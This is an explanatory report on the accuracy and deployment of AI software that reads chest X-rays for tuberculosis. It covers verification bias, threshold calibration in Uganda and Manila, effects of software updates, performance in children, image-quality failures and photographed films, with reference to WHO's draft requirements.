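Another 12 people were treated for TB a median of 32 months later. Six of them already had TB-type lesions on their first scan, when their sputum tests were negative. Some may have caught TB afterwards, since the disease was very common in Khayelitsha, but the scans suggest that several already had early TB when the study began.

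The scan is not a perfect reference either. Of the 29 people with TB-type lesions at the start, 17 had no TB diagnosis during the study. Almost half of the 29 had had TB before, and old damage is hard to tell from new disease. When the researchers used these lesions as the reference, the three CAD products had AUCs of 0.78–0.82. The AUCs were higher, at 0.86–0.89, for the 12 people who had TB-type lesions or scars at the start and a positive sputum test at some point. These results come from few people, all at high risk, so they are better evidence of what kind of disease sputum tests miss than of how common it is.

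*Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* (Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of sputum tests in the Vukuzazi survey using latent class analysis, a statistical method that treats no test as the truth. The method uses the pattern of results across symptoms, X-ray readings, Xpert Ultra and culture to estimate how often each is wrong. Estimated sensitivity was about 60% for Xpert Ultra (39% to 77%) and about 65% for culture (42% to 80%). The ranges are wide because there were few cases, and the estimates also depend on assumptions about which tests tend to make the same mistakes. Specificity was close to 100% for both, so a positive result is far more trustworthy than a negative one.

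### Cases that nobody looked for

If only people flagged by an X-ray reader give sputum, the tests can't find TB in anyone else. This causes verification bias: every confirmed case is one that the reader flagged, so the reader appears to have missed nobody.

Vukuzazi reduced the problem by using a low threshold and also testing people with symptoms. Even so, only 4,976 of the 9,914 participants had their sputum tested, according to *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis*. Most of the rest had no symptoms and a low score, but more than a thousand could not produce sputum in the camp.

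Keter and colleagues estimated how much missing test results affect measured sensitivity. They first calculated sensitivity using only people who had been tested, with a positive Xpert Ultra or culture as the reference. They then used statistical predictions to fill in results for people without a test.

| People included | Radiologist's sensitivity | CAD4TB version 7's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
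| Only those tested | 82.5% (72.4–90.4) | 90.1% (81.6–95.7) |
| Also those who qualified for a test but had none | 74.6% (63.0–84.7) | 86.0% (75.8–93.2) |
| Everybody | 59.0% (46.1–71.0) | 72.1% (59.7–82.8) |

The survey had confirmed fewer than a hundred cases, so adding a few predicted ones is enough to cause such large drops. The researchers consider the figures in the last row too low. In their models that also allow for errors in the sputum tests, sensitivity is about 84% for the radiologist and 89% for the software. The same kind of model gives 92% and 97% when it leaves out the untested people.

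Verification bias also makes it easy to overrate the software. Of the 19 people with TB whose X-rays the radiologist called normal, 15 had no symptoms and gave sputum only because their CAD4TB score was above the threshold. People with no symptoms, a normal reading and a score below the threshold gave no sputum, so any TB among them wasn't counted. The 15 cases therefore don't prove that the software sees disease that a radiologist can't, especially as the threshold was so low that it flagged about 60% of all participants.

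The 83% average from the African surveys has the same weakness, because prevalence surveys often leave the same group of people untested.

In *Population-scale cross-sectional observational study for AI-powered TB screening*, a study from Abu Dhabi, Munjal, Al Mahrooqi and colleagues (2025) tested a program called AIRIS-TB on over a million X-rays. The program is meant to report X-rays with no findings by itself and leave the rest to radiologists. The researchers reported an overall false negative rate of 1.57%, against 1.85% for radiologists, and a false negative rate of 0% for TB. Gulf News covered the result in *How UAE AI tool spots every TB case*.

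Whether the program found every case depends on whose sputum was tested. According to the study's abstract, the sputum tests were for "suspected TB", which implies that people whose X-rays aroused no suspicion were not tested. Suppose 1,000 of the people screened had TB, and the centre suspected it in 800 of them and tested their sputum. A program that flagged all 800 would have a measured false negative rate of 0%, even though the other 200 went undiagnosed.

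Almost all of the million X-rays come from people without TB, so they do not solve this problem. The result supports only the narrower claim that the program flagged the cases the screening centre already knew about. This is still useful, since a program that missed known cases would be unsafe. But Munjal and colleagues suggest that the program could report up to 80% of routine X-rays without a radiologist, and the people in that 80% are the least likely to have had a sputum test. The health company M42 developed the program, and the screening centre in the study belongs to the same group, so an independent test would be valuable.

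### Learning the machine instead of the disease

A network trained on accurate labels can still learn the wrong patterns, a problem called shortcut learning. Training reinforces any pattern associated with the TB label, even one unrelated to the lungs. If most of the X-rays with TB came from one hospital, the network may learn to recognise that hospital's machine from its contrast, its image borders or the letters that mark the patient's left side.

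Suppose a developer collects 500 X-rays from a TB hospital, 450 of which show TB, and 500 from a routine check-up centre, 50 of which show TB. A network that flags every image from the hospital, whatever the lungs look like, will have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Testing it on new images from the same two places will give about the same result, so the developer may not notice anything wrong. At a remote clinic, where one machine takes every X-ray, the network will flag nearly everyone or almost no one.

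The best protection against shortcuts is to test the software at places that supplied no training images, on people with and without TB who were X-rayed on the same machine, so that recognising the machine doesn't help. The seven-country comparison of clinic patients is reassuring on this point, because the best products could hardly have done so well by recognising machines, though smaller shortcuts could still affect their scores. A heat map sometimes reveals a shortcut, for example by highlighting a marker outside the chest, but a map that highlights the lungs doesn't prove that the software is using signs of TB.

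### The evidence WHO asks for

WHO (2024) set out in a draft specification what manufacturers must submit for it to assess their CAD software. They must measure accuracy against a microbiological reference (culture or a WHO-recommended rapid molecular test) and a clinical reference, which the draft describes only as a "suggestive clinical presentation of pulmonary TB". Manufacturers that use any other reference, such as clinicians' readings or another CAD product's output, must justify it. Studies that measure only agreement, with no reference standard, are not sufficient.

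In these tests, the software and at least three trained radiologists must read X-rays from the same people, and researchers compare both sets of readings with the reference. The radiologists should not know the software's results or the reference results. The test images must be separate from the training images and come from at least two WHO regions.

The draft also recommends that a case-control study have at least 760 people with confirmed TB and more than 1,500 without it. The study by Scott and colleagues, with 501 and 938, would fall short on both. A study that screens a whole population in which 2% have TB should have more than 15,350 participants, because a smaller study would find too few cases to measure sensitivity well.

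The rules for training are looser. Manufacturers should document the people, X-ray machines, reference standards and label definitions behind their training data, which would help an assessor spot a likely shortcut. They give this information to WHO, but the draft does not require them to publish it. The draft also does not say whether the training labels should come from radiologists or a laboratory. Its only guidance on verification bias is a general instruction to minimise bias and follow published guidelines.

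### Should software learn from radiologists?

The main argument for human labels is that they are plentiful. Hospitals already have radiologists' reports for huge numbers of X-rays, while laboratory results exist only for people who gave sputum. Laboratory labels would also leave out many people with TB. Esmail and colleagues point out that 38% of the TB cases countries report worldwide have no bacteriological confirmation.

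Software trained on human labels can become more accurate than the people who supplied them. If each radiologist makes occasional random mistakes, the network mostly learns what the correct labels have in common. But it also learns the errors that most radiologists share. If they usually label faint early disease as normal, the network will too, which is a serious drawback for screening, where early disease is common.

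A network trained on laboratory labels could learn to recognise signs of TB that radiologists overlook, but these labels introduce errors of their own. A person with TB visible on the X-ray but a negative sputum test is labelled "no TB", which trains the network to ignore real disease. A positive test paired with an X-ray that shows no signs of TB can encourage shortcuts, because the network can match the label only by using something else, perhaps the person's apparent age or the X-ray machine used.

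It is probably best to train the software on human labels for most images and laboratory results wherever they exist. Experts could then re-read the X-rays on which the two disagree. The case for using laboratory results is much stronger in testing, because remote clinics use the software to find people with TB, and agreement with a radiologist is only a substitute for that. The test should include sputum results from people whom the software and the radiologist both cleared. If testing all of them costs too much, researchers can test a random sample and use it to estimate how many cases both missed.

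## Does one threshold work for every clinic and every patient?

A lower threshold finds more people with TB, but each extra case takes more laboratory tests. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR version 3.2, which scores X-rays from 0 to 1. Among people who scored 0.5 or more, the laboratory found one case for every 8 people it tested. Among those who scored between 0.1 and 0.5, it found one for every 83. Whether the second group is worth testing depends on how many tests the laboratory can run and how much harm a missed case would do.

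When a central service applies one threshold to all its clinics, the effects vary because the clinics' patients and laboratories differ. In Uganda, 9% of people under 40 had an AI score of 0.1 or more, compared with 26% of those aged 40 and over. Suppose two clinics each X-ray 100 people a day, one mostly young and the other mostly older. At a threshold of 0.1, the first sends about 9 people for a sputum test and the second about 26. The common four-module GeneXpert machine, which runs the Xpert test, can handle about 16 samples a day. With one machine each, the first clinic has spare capacity while the second has a growing backlog. Raising the threshold for both clears the backlog, but the first clinic then misses cases it could have found.

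A Nigerian programme set its threshold for testing at a CAD4TB score of 40, and 41% of the people screened reached it, according to *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB*. About 96 people a day needed a test, three times as many as the programme's two machines could handle. More than a third of the samples had to go to another laboratory or wait longer than the 48-hour target.

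### The same score in different patients

In Uganda, 37% of people under 40 who scored 0.9 or more had a positive Xpert result, compared with 16% of older people with the same scores. Older lungs have more scars and other diseases that the software can mistake for TB.

Past TB has an even larger effect on scores. Of the 724 people in the Ugandan study who had been treated for TB before, 344 (48%) scored at least 0.5, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Some of them had TB again, and earlier treatment made a positive sputum test more likely. But a scar alone can produce a high score, so many of these flags are false alarms. A higher threshold for this group would save tests but miss relapses in people at high risk.

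HIV tends to cause the opposite error. WHO's 2021 toolkit for programmes, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, explains that TB forms lung cavities less often in people with HIV. The signs on the X-ray are fainter, so the software is more likely to miss the disease.

Scott and colleagues measured how well CAD4TB version 7 separated people with and without TB within each group in their South African study.

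| Group | AUC in this group | AUC in everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 0.76 (0.70–0.81) | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) |
| Living with HIV | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) |
| Had TB before | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) |

A separate threshold can correct for scores that are too high or too low across a whole group. If scars added 0.2 to the score of everyone with past TB, sick or healthy, raising their threshold by 0.2 would fully correct for it. A separate threshold can't fix a low AUC, which means that the scores of sick and healthy people overlap. For people with HIV, a lower threshold finds more cases but also causes more false alarms than it would in other people. Missed cases are especially serious in older people and people with HIV, because TB is more often fatal for them.

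CAD4TB was also less accurate in people without symptoms, but a clinic can ask about symptoms and use the answer to decide whom to test. In Uganda, among people with scores between 0.1 and 0.5, those with TB symptoms were more likely to have a positive test than those without. If a clinic tests everyone with symptoms, whatever their score, it needs the threshold only for people without symptoms.

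### Thresholds by age and sex in Uganda

Sung and colleagues worked from tents near health facilities, markets and transport hubs around Kampala between June 2022 and March 2024. They X-rayed people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. At first they asked for sputum only from people who scored above 0.5. They lowered the threshold to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later. Of the 7,219 people with a valid Xpert result, 382 (5.3%) were positive.

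The researchers did not ask the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1 for sputum, so the study's sensitivity estimate depends on an assumption about how many of them would have tested positive. They used 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that gave everyone an Xpert test, and also tried 0.3%, the estimated national rate.

| Assumed rate below 0.1 | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
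| 0.1% | 0.5 | 79.1% (74.3–83.2) | 94.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 89.9% (86.1–92.7) | 83.6% |
| 0.3% | 0.5 | 65.6% (60.7–70.2) | 94.8% |
| 0.3% | 0.1 | 74.5% (69.9–78.7) | 83.5% |

The assumption matters so much because the untested group is so large. If 0.1% of that group had TB, the software missed about 44 people, and if 0.3% did, it missed about 132. At the 0.1% rate, a software threshold of 0.1 almost exactly meets WHO's new minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for a test used alone, but at the 0.3% rate it misses a quarter of cases. The lower rate is more plausible, since people with nearly clear X-rays should have less TB than the country as a whole, but the study can't confirm it.

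Specificity barely changes between the two assumptions and is far higher than in the South African study. The Ugandan figures include everyone with a clear X-ray, as a real screening programme would.

The researchers then tested whether separate thresholds for each age and sex would do better. For each group, they estimated the score at which 2% of people would test positive for TB and used it as the threshold for testing. They repeated this for 1%.

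| Group | Threshold for a 1% chance | Threshold for a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Single threshold with the same specificity | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The thresholds differed a lot, but using them instead of a single threshold raised sensitivity only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9% with the 2% thresholds and from 83.5% to 85.1% with the 1% thresholds. The second difference could easily be due to chance. The gain was probably small mainly because 272 of the 382 people with a positive test scored 0.9 or more, so almost any threshold would flag them. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same people, which tends to make results look better than they would elsewhere.

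Finding two more cases in every hundred is still worthwhile if it only takes a line of code. But these thresholds make the tests equally productive in each group without giving each group an equal chance of being found. When the researchers split people by sex alone, the 2% thresholds were 0.52 for men and 0.81 for women. Rounded to 0.5 and 0.8, these thresholds would flag 250 of the 289 men with a positive test (87%) but only 70 of the 93 women (75%). A threshold of 0.5 for everyone would flag 77 of the women (83%). A programme that adopts separate thresholds should decide whether it accepts the lower detection rate among women.

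### How a project in Manila chose its number

In the Tondo screening project that Carnimeo and colleagues describe, radiologists at first read the X-rays without software and referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. To introduce CAD4TB version 7 with little disruption, the team ran the same 641 images through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have produced the same number of referrals, though not necessarily of the same people. The team started with a slightly lower threshold, 25, to miss fewer cases.

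The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people the software flagged. The project screened up to 87 people a day, so it could refer at most about 35% of them. After two weeks the referral rate was 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. They raised it again, to 32, nearly eight months later, in July 2023.

| Threshold | People screened | Referred because of their score | Positive among those tested | Cases found per 100 screened |
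|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 33 (37.5%) | 2 of 32 (6.2%) | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 2,608 (32.6%) | 392 of 2,585 (15.2%) | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 1,396 (24.7%) | 239 of 1,377 (17.4%) | 4.2 |

The project reports 633 cases among 14,739 people screened, a yield of 4.3%. The three rows add up to only 13,740 people, which would make the yield 4.6%.

Before the last change, the team checked how many cases a higher threshold would have missed. Moving from 28 to 32 would have saved 402 Xpert tests and missed 7 of the 340 cases found so far (2%). The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases (26%). The team considered that unacceptable, and it is a good argument against relying on the default.

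After the threshold changed, the yield fell by much more than 2%, from 4.9 to 4.2 cases per 100 people. The new threshold can explain only a small part of this drop. The rest probably comes from chance or from differences between the people screened in different months, so a programme shouldn't judge a new threshold by its yield alone.

This kind of calibration keeps referrals within the laboratory's capacity and makes each test more likely to find a case. It can't show how many people with TB the project missed, because most people below the threshold gave no sputum (the verification bias described earlier). The 7 missed cases include only people who scored 28 to 31. Anyone with symptoms also gave sputum, whatever their score. Among people who scored 24 to 27, 1 of 53 samples was positive (1.9%), about the same rate as for scores of 28 to 31 (7 of 473, or 1.5%). These numbers are tiny, but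 they don't suggest that people who score below 28 are free of TB.

The study reports sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising the threshold can't increase sensitivity within one group of people, so the two figures can't both be the share of all TB cases that the software found.

### What a software update does

Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working when the manufacturer releases a new version of the software. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had TB according to Xpert Ultra, through versions 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1. The median score was 0.35 with the old version and 0.61 with the new one.

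| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A programme that installed the update and kept its old threshold would have needed 570 more tests (36%) and found 17 more cases, or one for every 34 extra tests. Some programmes would gladly accept that trade-off, but here it would have happened without anyone choosing it. Once the researchers reset the threshold to 0.480, the new version performed about the same as the old one.

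The update did improve the ranking of some patients. Among men aged 55 and over who had had TB before, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.72. But most of the overall improvement came at thresholds too high for screening, where the software finds only 25% to 75% of cases. The 36% is also specific to this collection of X-rays, because a radiologist had judged nearly everyone's X-ray abnormal. A programme that screens the general public would start from a lower referral rate and might see a larger or smaller jump.

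Software updates can also lower scores. Experts advised the Tondo team that CAD4TB version 7 would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. A programme that kept its old threshold after that update would send fewer people for tests and miss more cases, but laboratory staff would see only a lighter workload.

When the software runs on a central server, an update reaches every clinic at once. When it runs on offline laptops, some clinics may use the new version for weeks while others use the old one, so the same threshold means different things in the two versions. Codlin and colleagues say that developers have given programmes little guidance on handling new versions. A central service can test each new version before it goes live by running it on a stored set of the service's own X-rays with laboratory results.

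### Children

WHO's recommendation does not cover children under 15. WHO's calibration toolkit also advises leaving them out of calibration studies because too little is known about how the software performs in this age group.

Some programmes use the software on children anyway. In Mali, it flagged three of a coughing mother's five children, and Michigan Public reported that the three would soon start six months of antibiotics. The story doesn't give their ages or specify whether a laboratory test would come first. One of the programme's officers said that children often struggle to cough up sputum, and the programme no longer asks for it when an X-ray looks clear.

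Skipping the test is risky in children, because the software misses many who have TB. Carvalho, da Silva and colleagues (2026) tested CAD4TB version 7.1 on 179 patients aged 0 to 14 at a children's hospital in Rio de Janeiro (*Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis*). The software found 13 of the 25 children with laboratory-confirmed TB, a sensitivity of 52% (32% to 72%), with a specificity of 86%. The manufacturer's staff took part in the study. Carvalho and colleagues cite a Gambian study in which sensitivity was 19%. The review *From gaps to progress* reports a sensitivity of 43% to 50% for version 7 in children from several countries.

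Most products were trained on adult X-rays, and TB looks different in children. It often appears as swollen lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, sometimes without any patches in the lungs. A lower threshold would find more of these children, but with an AUC of 0.71 in the Brazilian study, it would also flag many healthy ones. Retraining helps somewhat. In an earlier test in South African children, CAD4TB's AUC for identifying X-rays that looked like TB rose from 0.58 to 0.72 after additional training on children's X-rays.

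An AI flag can still help clinicians decide to examine a child, but a low score is a poor reason to skip the examination, especially when the child lives with someone who may have TB.

### What local calibration costs

The most informative method is to test everyone's sputum for a while, whatever their score. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a study from rural South Africa, recommends such a pilot because a programme can't otherwise see the cases that would fall below whatever threshold it chooses. WHO's toolkit calculates that the pilot must include 138 people with TB to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. The rarer TB is, the more people a programme has to test to find that many cases. The last column is based on one Xpert test per person at the toolkit's assumed price of $13.

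| Share of people with TB | People to test | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (triage in a busy TB clinic) | 690 | $8,970 |
| 2% (screening in a badly affected community) | 6,900 | $89,700 |
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 |

Setting a separate threshold for people with HIV would require another 138 cases among them. No single remote clinic could find that many, but a central service might. Twenty similar clinics testing 345 people each would reach 6,900 in total. WHO's toolkit allows several sites to share a study as long as their patients and settings are alike, so a city hospital's results shouldn't set the threshold for village screening.

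A programme can reduce the number of new tests it needs by using old results. If it has X-rays and laboratory results from 138 people with TB and 138 without, it can estimate sensitivity and specificity and may need no new tests. But stored cases usually come from clinics, where patients are sicker and their X-rays score higher, so a threshold that finds 90% of them could miss many of the milder cases in a community.

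Participants in national surveys are more like the people a screening programme will see. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (2024) used Lesotho's 2019 survey, in which only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray gave sputum, and tried six ways of handling the missing sputum results. Scott and colleagues report that the study found CAD4TB version 7 needed a threshold of 9 to reach 90% sensitivity. The South African communities needed 5, and the Tondo project used 28 and then 32 with the same version. The projects had different aims, so the thresholds aren't strictly comparable, but none would be a safe default for the others.

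Adjusting the threshold during routine work, as in Tondo, requires no extra tests. It suits a small project that needs a workable threshold quickly, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a measure of missed cases.

Many programmes do none of this. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025), an opinion article from Médecins Sans Frontières, says that many users don't know they can change the threshold, and that WHO's method takes more time and money than some projects have. These users rely on the manufacturer's recommended threshold, which can itself be unclear. For CAD4TB version 7, the Tondo study reports a recommended threshold of 60 and the South African study reports 50. The Brazilian study lists settings of 30, 50 and 70 for version 7.1.

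Another objection, to local calibration itself, is that it can hide a budget decision inside a medical one. A nurse in Tondo sees that a patient is below the threshold, but not that the threshold is 28 partly because the laboratory could take only 30 samples a day. The patient goes home believing the X-ray was clear, when a better-funded project might have asked for a sputum sample.

Limits on testing are a legitimate medical concern. If samples pile up, results come late, and in a district like Tondo, where people often move for work, a patient may have left before the result arrives. But the limits can change. The Tondo project bought two more GeneXpert machines and hired technicians to run them, and it still chose to raise the threshold to 32. That threshold would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 cases. At $13 a test, the saving is about $5,200, or roughly $750 per missed case. Another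 funder might have paid for those tests. A programme can make such funding possible by publishing, next to its threshold, the number of tests it can afford and its best estimate of the number of cases it is missing.

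## What happens when the uploaded image is poor?

CAD software calculates a score from an image's pixel values, so it will score a blurred chest X-ray or even an X-ray of a knee. It can reject an image only if the developer has built a separate check to do so.

If the quality check catches a bad image, the clinic gets an error message and knows that the X-ray still needs reading. A bad image that the check misses is more dangerous because the clinic gets an ordinary-looking score, and a nurse who sees 0.12 on the screen can't tell from it that the top of one lung is missing from the picture.

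### From the patient to the score

Products differ in what they reject, so the last column of this table is only a rough guide.

| What goes wrong | Effect | What the clinic probably sees |
|---|---|---|
| Patient stands at an angle | One lung looks paler than the other | Ordinary score |
| Patient doesn't breathe in fully | Lungs look small and pale, especially at the bottom | Ordinary score |
| Patient moves during the exposure | Blur hides small patches | Ordinary score |
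| Necklace, button or plait covers part of a lung | A pale shape appears on the image | Ordinary score |
| Machine gives too little radiation | The image is grainy | Ordinary score, or an error if severe |
| Image cuts off part of a lung | Any disease there is invisible | Either |
| Black and white are reversed | Healthy lungs look pale | Either |
| Record has no age or the wrong one | The software may score a child as an adult | Ordinary score |
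| Staff file the image under the wrong patient | The right score goes to the wrong person | Ordinary score |
| Software can't read the file format | No analysis takes place | Error |
| Upload fails | The image never arrives | Error, or no result at all |

TB shows up as pale patches, so anything that makes a lung paler will probably raise the score and may cause a false alarm. Blur and cropping hide disease, so they are more likely to cause a missed case. *Bridging the analog divide* warns that rotation and misalignment can also affect how the software reads proper DICOM files.

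Portable machines make some of these faults more likely because they are usually less powerful than fixed ones. Either the exposure takes longer, which gives the patient more time to move, or the image comes out grainier.

Two machines can also produce different images of the same chest, because each manufacturer's program adjusts the contrast and sharpens edges before it saves the file. The first layer of a neural network responds to edges, so extra sharpening changes the numbers that reach every later layer. Suppose it adds 1 to *z*, the total that the software turns into a score, and the threshold is 0.3. If a patient's *z* goes from −4 to −3, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and stays below the threshold. If *z* goes from −1.5 to −0.5, the score rises from 0.18 to 0.38 and crosses it. Small differences in image quality therefore matter most for people whose scores are already near the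 threshold. In a Zambian study covered by 2 Minute Medicine, a machine left the same marks on every image, which may have affected the software.

The DICOM file specifies how to display the image, including whether low pixel values mean black or white. If a program misreads that entry, the lungs appear pale and the bones dark. A person would notice at once, but a network not trained on such images could give it almost any score. Other entries record which way the patient faced and which side is the left. Without them, a program may analyse a mirror image, with the heart on the wrong side and the heat map over the wrong lung.

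An image filed under the wrong patient's name is the hardest fault for software to detect, because the image itself has no defect. If a technician swaps the X-rays of a healthy patient and a sick one, the clinic tests the healthy patient's sputum and sends the sick patient home.

### How often the software gives no score

*Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps et al., 2026) covers a health centre in Maputo, Mozambique, that used qXR version 4. Of 2,695 patients who had an X-ray there, 270 (10%) had no valid software result. The software marks some images "invalid" by its own criteria, but the centre's data don't include the reasons.

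The X-ray machine and the software were poorly connected, so staff had to transfer images by hand. Power cuts, failed synchronisation and the lack of a trained technician also kept some patients from getting a reading. The software read X-rays from only 238 of the 487 new patients at the centre's clinic for advanced HIV. Clinicians diagnosed TB in 34 of the other 249.

Failures were much rarer in two research projects. In the Khayelitsha study, Esmail and colleagues got valid scores for 247 of 249 X-rays from CAD4TB, and for 248 each from qXR and Lunit's software. *Evaluation of an ultra-portable X-ray system with automated interpretation* (Salindri, Bampi and colleagues, 2025) reports both a software score and a TB result for all but one of 3,409 men screened in a Brazilian prison. Since qXR did well in Khayelitsha, the 10% failure rate in Maputo was probably due more to staffing, electricity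 and connections than to the software's ability to read X-rays.

X-rays also went unread during routine screening in Ho Chi Minh City. The project that supplied the images for *Bridging the analog divide* held 133 screening events, and at 21 of them the software failed to read at least 90% of participants' X-rays on the spot. The researchers left those events out of their accuracy study. This is reasonable for measuring how well software reads an image, but the result does not cover patients whose images it never read.

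Suppose the software has 90% sensitivity on the images it can read, and 10% of images fail, equally often in people with and without TB. If clinics treat a missing score as a clear X-ray, they find 81% of the people with TB (90% of the 90% whose images can be read). A study that excludes the failed images would still report 90%. Clinics should therefore treat a missing score as "not read", and their screens should display it quite differently from a low score.

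### Ultra-portable machines

The Brazilian study's results for the machines themselves are encouraging. The team carried a battery-powered Fujifilm Xair into the cell blocks and X-rayed a median of 40 people a day. They asked everyone for sputum, whatever the X-ray showed, so verification bias is much less of a problem than in most screening studies. Lunit's software had an AUC of 0.89 (0.86 to 0.93). At 70% specificity, it detected 123 of the 139 people with TB (88.5%), just below WHO's 2014 target of 90%.

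The study shows that images from a machine of this size can be good enough for useful screening when trained staff take them. It had no fixed machine for comparison, so it can't show whether a larger one would have done better. The finding may not hold for every combination of portable machine and software. The Stop TB Partnership's guide covers which products are compatible and is worth consulting before buying either.

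### Photographs of X-ray films

Many clinics still have older machines that produce film. Even clinics with digital machines often print films for patients to take to another doctor. Most CAD software accepts only DICOM files, but some products can also read a photograph of a film, usually saved as a JPEG.

Photographing a printed X-ray loses information. The printer in the Ho Chi Minh City study could produce 16,384 shades of grey, while an ordinary JPEG stores 256 and its compression discards fine detail. The photo may also have glare, blur, a tilted view or ripple patterns, which are uncommon in the digital X-rays that developers mostly use for training.

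*Bridging the analog divide* measured how using phone photos of X-ray films affects Genki, made by the Indian company DeepTek. The researchers, who were independent of the company, printed on film the digital X-rays of 1,466 adults, 58 of whom had TB. They photographed each film with a phone, and DeepTek ran Genki version 3.4.2 on both the original DICOM files and the JPEG photos.

Among people without TB, the scores were higher on photographs than on DICOM files. The median rose from 0.01 to 0.03, and the highest-scoring quarter began at 0.15 instead of 0.05. Among people with TB, the median was 0.78 on DICOM files and 0.75 on photographs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

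The AUC was 0.94 for DICOM files and 0.92 for photographs, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.19). The study included only 58 people with TB, so it could have missed a real difference. The effect is much clearer in specificity, which the researchers could measure in 1,408 people.

| Sensitivity | DICOM threshold | DICOM specificity | Photograph threshold | Photograph specificity |
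|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.3% | 0.406 | 95.2% | 0.410 | 92.1% |
| 87.9% | 0.250 | 90.9% | 0.240 | 81.6% |
| 91.4% | 0.200 | 89.3% | 0.230 | 81.1% |

Suppose a central service uses DICOM files to set its threshold at 0.20, which would cause about 151 false alarms in this group. A clinic with a film machine then joins and sends photographs. Photographs cause about 266 false alarms at a threshold of 0.23, so they must cause at least that many at 0.20. The laboratory would have to test at least 115 more people without TB. It might find extra cases, but no more than five, because the DICOM files had already revealed 53 of the 58.

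The opposite mistake, applying a threshold of 0.23 set on photographs to DICOM files, did less harm here and would miss at most two more of the 58 cases. If a product gives photographs lower scores than DICOM files, using a threshold set on DICOM files for photographs would miss cases instead, so each product needs its own test.

Giving photographs a separate threshold solves only part of the problem, because the scores of healthy people moved closer to those of people with TB. Raising the threshold for photographs to 0.41 increases specificity to 92.1%, but the software then finds only 46 of the 58 cases.

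A clinic that has only film may still benefit. The researchers also asked ten local TB clinicians to read the original digital images. When only signs of TB counted as a positive reading, the clinicians found 79.0% of the cases on average, with a specificity of 84.8%. At about the same sensitivity, Genki had a specificity of 92.1% on photographs. The study counted people with two normal readings as free of TB without testing them, so these figures probably overstate the software's accuracy, but the comparison between file formats should be more reliable.

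The photographs were also about as good as phone photographs of film get. The researchers mounted each film on a light box in a dark room and photographed it with a 48-megapixel phone on a tripod. They did not test photographs of films held up to a window.

### Two other studies of photographed film

An earlier comparison found smaller differences. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (2024) tested qXR version 3.2 on 1,278 X-rays from Bihar, India, both as DICOM files and as phone photographs of printed film. The software flagged 92.2% of the X-rays that a panel of radiologists considered positive when it read DICOM files, and 90.8% when it read photographs. It cleared 82.1% of the negative ones from DICOM files and 79.2% from photographs. Neither difference was statistically significant.

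Although these averages are similar, results changed for some patients. At the threshold of 0.5, the software gave a different answer on the photograph than on the DICOM file for 121 of the 1,278 people (9.5%). It flagged 57 of them only on the DICOM file and 64 only on the photograph, so the totals barely changed. Radiologists were also inconsistent. One changed their answer for 24% of the pairs and another for 7%.

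Both of these studies printed digital X-rays on film, so neither tested images from an old film machine. *Mobile phone-based computer-aided chest X-ray detects TB*, by Desita, Tadesse and colleagues, did test such images, using 498 films from Ethiopia and Guinea-Bissau. According to Medscape, the patients were adults whose TB symptoms had lasted through a two-week follow-up and whose sputum had either shown no TB bacteria under a microscope or not been tested.

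At a threshold of 0.5, qXR found 76.5% of the patients with Xpert-confirmed TB, with a specificity of 85.9%. One experienced Ethiopian radiologist had a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 91.9%, and another had 76.5% and 82.3%. The published percentages suggest there were only about 17 confirmed cases, of which the software found 13. With so few cases, the software's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 93%, so the study can't show that software and radiologists are equally good.

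The 498-film study also can't show how much photographing the films reduced accuracy, because they had no digital originals. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers called it a pilot that needs further validation. Dennis Robert, an employee of the manufacturer Qure.ai, co-wrote the 2024 comparison. *AI Matches Radiologists in Detecting TB From Photographed Chest X-Rays*, in Medical Dialogues, lists a D. Robert as a co-author of the 498-film study.

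### WHO's draft rules on images

WHO's draft specification for manufacturers, *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (February 2024), would rule out photographs by accepting only DICOM files from fully digital machines as input. Software could use JPEG or PNG for its reports, but not for the images it analyses. The draft's reasons are that JPEG compression can lose critical information and that JPEG files lack DICOM's medical data.

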